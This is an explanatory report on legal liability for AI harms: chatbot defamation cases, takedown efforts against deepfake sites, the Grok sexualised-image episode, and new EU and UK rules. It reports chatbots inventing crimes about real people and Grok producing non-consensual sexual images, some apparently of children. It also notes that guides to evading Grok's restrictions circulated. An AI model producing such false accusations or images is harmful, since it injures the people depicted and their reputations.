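Warnings are the most visible precaution, but lawsuits can't be why companies first introduced them. Riehl had already seen OpenAI's disclaimers when he asked about the gun rights group, before Walters sued. The judgment in OpenAI's favour gives companies a reason to keep their warnings and make them prominent. They have less reason to make the answers more accurate, unless courts also require evidence of careful design, as Cason did to some extent.

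Filters on names are more closely linked to liability. In 2023 an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been in prison for bribery. By late 2024, ChatGPT would stop mid-answer rather than write his name. His threat is the most likely explanation, though other changes at OpenAI could have contributed. A filter like this stops the false claim, but it restricts a lot of lawful speech to correct one error, because it also blocks true information about an elected politician and anyone who shares his name.

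In November 2025, Google removed Gemma, a model meant for developers, from AI Studio, a website where people could easily try it. US senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented a sexual assault allegation against her. Google continued to offer the model to developers in other ways. Less than two weeks before the removal, Starbuck had sued over Google's AI tools, including Gemma. The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have contributed to the decision, but Blackburn's public complaint is at least as good an explanation.

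Meta made a different kind of change when it settled with Starbuck. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta hired him to advise on "ideological and political bias" in its chatbot. The hiring clearly followed from the lawsuit, but it could make the chatbot more careful about people with the means to sue than about people like Anna. There is no published evidence that it reduced false claims in general.

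In the Norwegian case, the most useful change came before noyb filed its complaint. OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer described the man as a murderer. Search also makes a chatbot more useful, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to add it. Companies have commercial reasons for most work on reducing hallucinations, so the effect of liability is difficult to isolate.

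Companies also offer forms for reporting errors, but these do not always work. Wolf River's managers tried Google's correction tools without success before they sued, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). The Munich publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter and an email on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. The lawyers submitted the form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

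The summary changed after a formal legal demand, which is some evidence that the threat of liability worked. The new version warned readers not to confuse one of the publishers with a dubious company. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning and argued that the court no longer needed to act. LG München I issued the order anyway, which exposes Google to a penalty if the claim returns, as a voluntary correction would not.

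Keene's amended complaint suggests why that matters. He says he told Google about the errors in May and June 2025 and that it privately apologised. In June 2026 a summary allegedly still stated that he was serving a life sentence, and in July another called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", although he says he never sold guns. If this is accurate, a year of complaints and a pending lawsuit did not stop the system from generating false claims about him. Because the system generates a new answer each time, removing one sentence doesn't prevent it from making the same accusation in different words.

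The evidence therefore links liability to a few corrections for people who complained, but not to a general fall in false claims. The formula for expected sanctions gives little reason to expect more from American lawsuits so far, since nine claims with no known award of damages cost these companies very little compared with their revenue. The German orders give companies a stronger incentive, but only to prevent claims that a court has already listed. Researchers could test whether the orders have a wider effect by searching for the same few thousand names every month in Germany and in countries without such rulings, and counting the false accusations in each.

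## What makes the suppliers of deepfake tools and websites stop?

Suppliers of deepfake tools have mostly stopped or changed when they risked losing something they needed to operate, such as a service provider or access to a country's users. The largest sexual deepfake website closed, saying a provider had dropped it. xAI and X restricted Grok in January 2026 while regulators were opening investigations and governments were blocking it. Fines and damages have played a smaller part. By early December 2026, no regulator or court appeared to have imposed a penalty over the Grok images.

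### The website that left Britain

MrDeepFakes, founded in 2018, let users upload sexual deepfakes, mostly of celebrities. In April 2024 the British government announced that it would make creating a sexual deepfake a crime, and within days the site blocked visitors from Britain.

The site blocked British visitors almost two years before the law it seems to have been reacting to took effect. The bill containing the creation offence lapsed when the prime minister called a general election the following month, and the offence came into force only in February 2026. The site had not blocked British visitors in January 2024, when the offence of sharing intimate images was extended to fakes, so the publicity around the announcement of the creation offence may have mattered as much as the law.

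The site lost little by leaving Britain, because it kept its visitors everywhere else and people in Britain could still reach it through a virtual private network.

Mr. Deepfakes closed everywhere in May 2025. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes a homepage notice that blamed lost data and a "critical service provider" that had permanently ended its service. The notice did not name the provider or explain why it withdrew. 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reported that the forums and videos were already gone.

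Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act about a week earlier, which may have worried the provider, although the removal duty would not apply for another year. Journalists in several countries were also about to publish their findings about who ran the site. The operators may have known this and preferred to blame a supplier. But if the notice is accurate, one company's decision shut down the site, which no prosecutor or claimant had managed to do. Like Lingo Telecom in the Kramer case, the provider probably had other customers to consider.

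### San Francisco's lawsuit

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). He relied on laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography, and on California's unfair competition law. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*.

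Chiu did not know who owned many of the websites. ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI* reports that his office traced some owners by contacting the companies that provided the sites' search traffic or handled their payments. A victim would have to find the owner and also show which site made her picture, and Chiu calls the second step almost impossible. The city can skip that step because it can sue over the whole business instead of a single image.

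The first settlement came in June 2025. Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties and to never again operate a site that helps people make deepfake pornography, according to MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025).

*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) gives the later results. By February 2026 the city had served court papers on eight defendants and settled with two, Briver and Richard Tang. It expected default judgments against at least three others and was still trying to serve one more. Eleven of the original websites had shut down, "at least in California".

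In an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Chiu's deputy said in early 2025 that 11 sites no longer existed. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* later counted ten that were offline or no longer accessible in California. Some operators may therefore have blocked California, where they faced a lawsuit, instead of shutting down, as MrDeepFakes blocked Britain.

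The city has apparently not published a count of sites that reopened under other names. It added new websites and owners to its complaint, but these could be competitors or old operators with new addresses. In either case, the trade continued. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, described a service in December 2026 that offered the first few images free to anyone with an email address.

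The ban on Briver probably matters more than its penalty. The 16 sites averaged 12.5 million visits each in six months. If one visit in 1,000 led to a $10 payment, an average site would have taken $125,000 over those six months. Briver paid $50,000 for each of its two sites. A company that can cover its penalty with a few months' sales has little reason to close unless a court also orders it to stop.

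Experts told the Daily Journal that lawsuits like this one could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech (*San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case*, 2025). The judge has not resolved that question and may never have to if the defendants settle or, like Kramer, stay away from court.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X users gained a feature that let them alter photographs by giving Grok a short text instruction. They found that they could reply to a woman's picture and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as nudes.

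*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI, first laughed at the images and praised the growth in X's users. X's safety account was sterner, but it directed its warning at users. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the account said at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The company had to do very little to issue this threat, and the images continued to appear.

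The restrictions on the tool came later. The table sets them beside the main pressures on the companies. Ofcom is Britain's communications regulator.

| Date in 2026 | Pressure | Response by X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 January | Ofcom demanded an explanation by 9 January; US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the apps | On 9 January, limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
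| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Ofcom opened an investigation | No new restriction announced |
| 14 January | California opened an investigation | Announced that Grok on X would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
| 15–16 January | First private lawsuit; California ordered xAI to stop | No new restriction announced |
| 23–26 January | Class action; 35 attorneys general demanded more; the European Commission opened an investigation | No new restriction announced |

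The dates suggest that regulators and governments had more influence than private claimants. The first restriction came on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and the second came two days after its formal investigation began. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, didn't sue until 15 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), so her lawsuit can't have caused either change, though the companies may have expected lawsuits.

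It is harder to say which official pressure worked. Ofcom can impose a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, but it had made no finding. The company immediately lost users through the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, and would have lost far more through removal from the app stores. Public anger prompted all of these threats and might have forced a change without them. X also said it would block some images only in countries where they were illegal, which is how MrDeepFakes and perhaps the Californian defendants had responded.

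The changes did not solve the problem. The attorneys general thought them insufficient, according to MLex's *US states demand more action from X to halt nonconsensual images* (2026). They wanted xAI to make Grok incapable of producing such images, delete the existing ones, and let X users control whether Grok could edit their pictures, according to the Washington State Attorney General. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly.

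### Eleven months without a penalty

Ofcom's case was still open in December 2026. One obstacle was the scope of Britain's Online Safety Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, Ofcom decided in February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI in this investigation. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate what people shared on X, but not xAI's supply of Grok.

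Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports one change that the inquiry produced. Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this immediately when the regulator raised it. In October Ofcom dropped that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. X had again responded to a regulator before any fine, though this change required little of X.

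The European Commission had not decided its case either. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that existing European law should have prevented the episode. That law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, but none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. Vergnolle also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A duty to assess risks is of little use if a company can leave out its riskiest product and wait almost a year for a decision.

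In the United States, three teenagers from Tennessee brought a proposed class action in March 2026. Virginia and Oregon, two of the states that had written to xAI in January, sued its owner, SpaceX, in November. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). If a court counted 10,000 violations, Virginia's claim would come to $25 million. Barmann had seen no update on California's investigation since January.

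Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, wants the court to order permanent safeguards in Grok. Such an order could help her more than damages would, because a payment for past images wouldn't stop Grok from making new ones.

Clubic reports that SpaceX, in its stock market listing documents, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros. That is about 150 euros for each sexualised image in the campaign group's estimate, though the figure may cover other disputes too. The expected liability may influence how SpaceX designs its next product, but SpaceX disclosed it five months after the January restrictions.

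Meanwhile, the companies have kept the focus on users. In July xAI sued a user for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, and it sends tips about such users to the American clearing house for these reports. But Dupré reports that, according to the clearing house, more than 90 per cent of xAI's tips lack the information needed to act on them. If so, xAI is making it harder to prosecute the users it reports.

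### Bans on the tools

The Grok images led to a European ban on nudification tools, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no such ban. Member state governments and the European Parliament both added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of the person in sexual activity without their explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out when a supplier breaks it:

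- The supplier intends the system to make such material.
- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably and correct misuse.

The first condition describes an ordinary nudification site. The second could apply to a general tool like Grok, whose makers could truthfully say they built it for other purposes. The ban does not cover edits that leave the same amount of the body exposed, so someone may still use AI to change the background of a beach photograph.

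Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that "we cannot enforce human behaviour here", so the law would target the technology. Euronews adds that the ban also affects users who exploit the tools. However, the AI Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity, so they could apply to a business that sells fakes but probably not to Tom.

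The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two. A nudification company with a turnover of 1 million euros therefore faces a fine of at most 70,000 euros, which could be less than its annual profit. The lower cap makes sense for a start-up that misreads a complicated regulation, but it also protects small companies whose whole business is illegal. An order to leave the market is a more serious threat to those companies than a fine.

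Enforcement is also uneven. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms, which should include Grok on X. National authorities will have to handle most small sites. In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

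*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is also questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users through their platforms. This may achieve more than fining the apps' makers one by one, because an app can change its name and owner in a day but still needs a way to reach customers.

Britain has chosen criminal liability for suppliers. In December 2025 the government promised to ban nudification tools. In January, while the Grok images were spreading, it said the new offence would cover companies that supply tools designed to create intimate images without consent. Because of the word "designed", the offence would be harder to apply to a general image tool with weak safeguards than to a site that advertises undressing. The European ban is better suited to general tools.

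In February 2026, the government announced a second measure, which would require platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report or face fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue and a possible block in Britain. The deadline is the same as in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the maximum fine would be much larger for a big company. The government also wanted victims to be able to report an image once instead of contacting every platform.

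In February, Parliament was considering both measures as amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. No one appears to have been prosecuted or fined under either measure by early December. Separately, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks to introduce safeguards against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### Treating a deepfake tool as a defective product

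Victims could also sue the makers of the tools, as they might sue the maker of a dangerous machine. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky argue in *Deepfake Liability* (2026) that this would work better than suing users or platforms, because users are hard to find and usually can't pay damages, and Section 230 protects American platforms. The companies that develop generative AI have money, profit from the technology and are best placed to make it safer.

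A product can have a design defect even if the factory built it exactly as planned. American courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would treat a generative AI tool as defective if it allows people to make sexual deepfakes of identifiable people easily, anonymously and without leaving a trace. They discuss two main safeguards:

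- **Traceability** means that someone can connect a fake to the user who made it.
- **Nonidentifiability** means that the tool does not produce sexual images of recognisable people.

X's two restrictions in January 2026 roughly matched these safeguards. Limiting the tool to paying subscribers meant that more of its users had given the company payment details. Blocking edits that put real people into revealing clothing was a form of nonidentifiability. Both took only days, which suggests a safer design was feasible. American federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a later improvement to prove that the earlier design was defective, but she can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

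She could also compare Grok with its competitors. Virginia's complaint alleges that xAI removed safeguards that were standard in the industry. Industry practice helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters, whose lawyers never proposed a better design, but it could hurt a company with weaker safeguards than its rivals.

Courts would first have to accept that an AI tool is a product. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product, but other courts may disagree.

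### Compensation and surrender of profits

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose that companies should compensate victims and could also have to give up their profits from the fakes. The two remedies deter in different ways.

Suppose the supplier of a nudification tool earns 1 from each fake, and each fake does 50,000 worth of harm. If the supplier has to pay full compensation for more than one fake in 50,000, it loses money. A low chance of liability can therefore deter the supplier even though it would not deter Tom, who values his one fake at 500. This works only if the supplier has enough money to pay and at least a few victims discover which tool made their fakes.

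Making suppliers surrender their profits is useful when victims can't prove their losses, but on its own it deters suppliers only if they are almost certain to have to pay. A supplier that earns 1 million from sexual fakes and has a 30 per cent chance of having to give it all back can still expect to keep 700,000. When a tool has many other uses, the profits from fakes are also hard to calculate. If an outcry over fake nudes brings new users to a social network, a court would have to decide how much of its later advertising revenue came from the fakes.

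### Open models, foreign sites and over-blocking

Liability for design works best against a company that runs its model on its own computers, because the company can see requests, keep records and improve its filters. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it, including by removing many of its safeguards. Its developer can't identify these users or repair their copies.

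Courts could hold the developer of an open model liable for its choices before release, such as training the model on pornography or publishing it without testing. But if they also held the developer liable for whatever strangers later did to the model, few companies would publish one, and researchers and small businesses would lose a useful resource. The European ban sets a reasonable limit by applying to tools that make sexual fakes without significant technical modification. It covers someone who adapts an open model for undressing people and sells access to it, but may not cover the original developer.

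Foreign suppliers present the same problem as Rotondo did while he was abroad. San Francisco expects several default judgments, but a company that ignores a lawsuit may also ignore the judgment. Victims would gain more from design liability against large AI companies. Some users would then move to worse sites, but others wouldn't bother. Tom might make a fake nude of Anna from her photograph if the button is already in an app on his phone, but not if he has to find and pay an unfamiliar website.

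Over-blocking is a danger even when the law works as intended. Suppose people ask a tool for a million altered pictures of real people a day, and 1,000 of these would be sexual deepfakes. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the deepfakes and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of everything else would block 990 deepfakes and 9,990 lawful pictures. A company that is liable for the deepfakes it misses, but not for the lawful pictures it refuses, has a reason to make the filter even stricter.

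This may be acceptable for sexual images, since a swimwear company or a woman editing her own holiday photograph can use other software. A filter that blocked images of every identifiable person would be much worse because it would also block political satire. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues limit their proposal to sexual deepfakes and accept that product liability may not apply to political ones, but they expect the safeguards to discourage harmful political fakes too. Traceability could have that effect, but it could equally deter an anonymous satirist who has good reason to fear his government.

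### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. It will make manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. It will apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover the Grok images of January.

The directive covers only some kinds of harm.

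| Harm to Anna from a fake nude | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Therapy costs or wages lost because of that illness | Yes |
| Pain and suffering from that illness | If national law allows it |
| Humiliation or distress that does not amount to an illness | No |
| Damage to her reputation | No |
| Loss of privacy | No |
| A job offer withdrawn because an employer saw the picture | No, unless it resulted from a covered injury |

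Under the directive, a company cannot claim, and a director who loses a contract over a fake racist video would have no claim for that loss alone. The directive adds a remedy for victims who become ill, but other victims still have only their existing remedies, including those under national defamation and privacy laws.

Several rules help those it does cover. The manufacturer's liability is not reduced because someone else, such as Tom, also contributed to the harm. If Anna presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company rebuts this. A breach of the new ban on nudification tools might qualify, but no court has decided this.

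Under the directive, Anna may be able to sue the importer or authorised representative of a manufacturer outside the European Union, but a nudification site that sells directly to users may have neither. Free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds a paid tool from it can be liable for the finished product.

Anna would still have to prove which tool made the picture. Since 2 December, the AI Act has required older generative AI systems as well as new ones to put a machine-readable mark on their output. If the mark survives cropping and reposting, it can show that an AI system made the picture, but the Act does not require the mark to identify the system.
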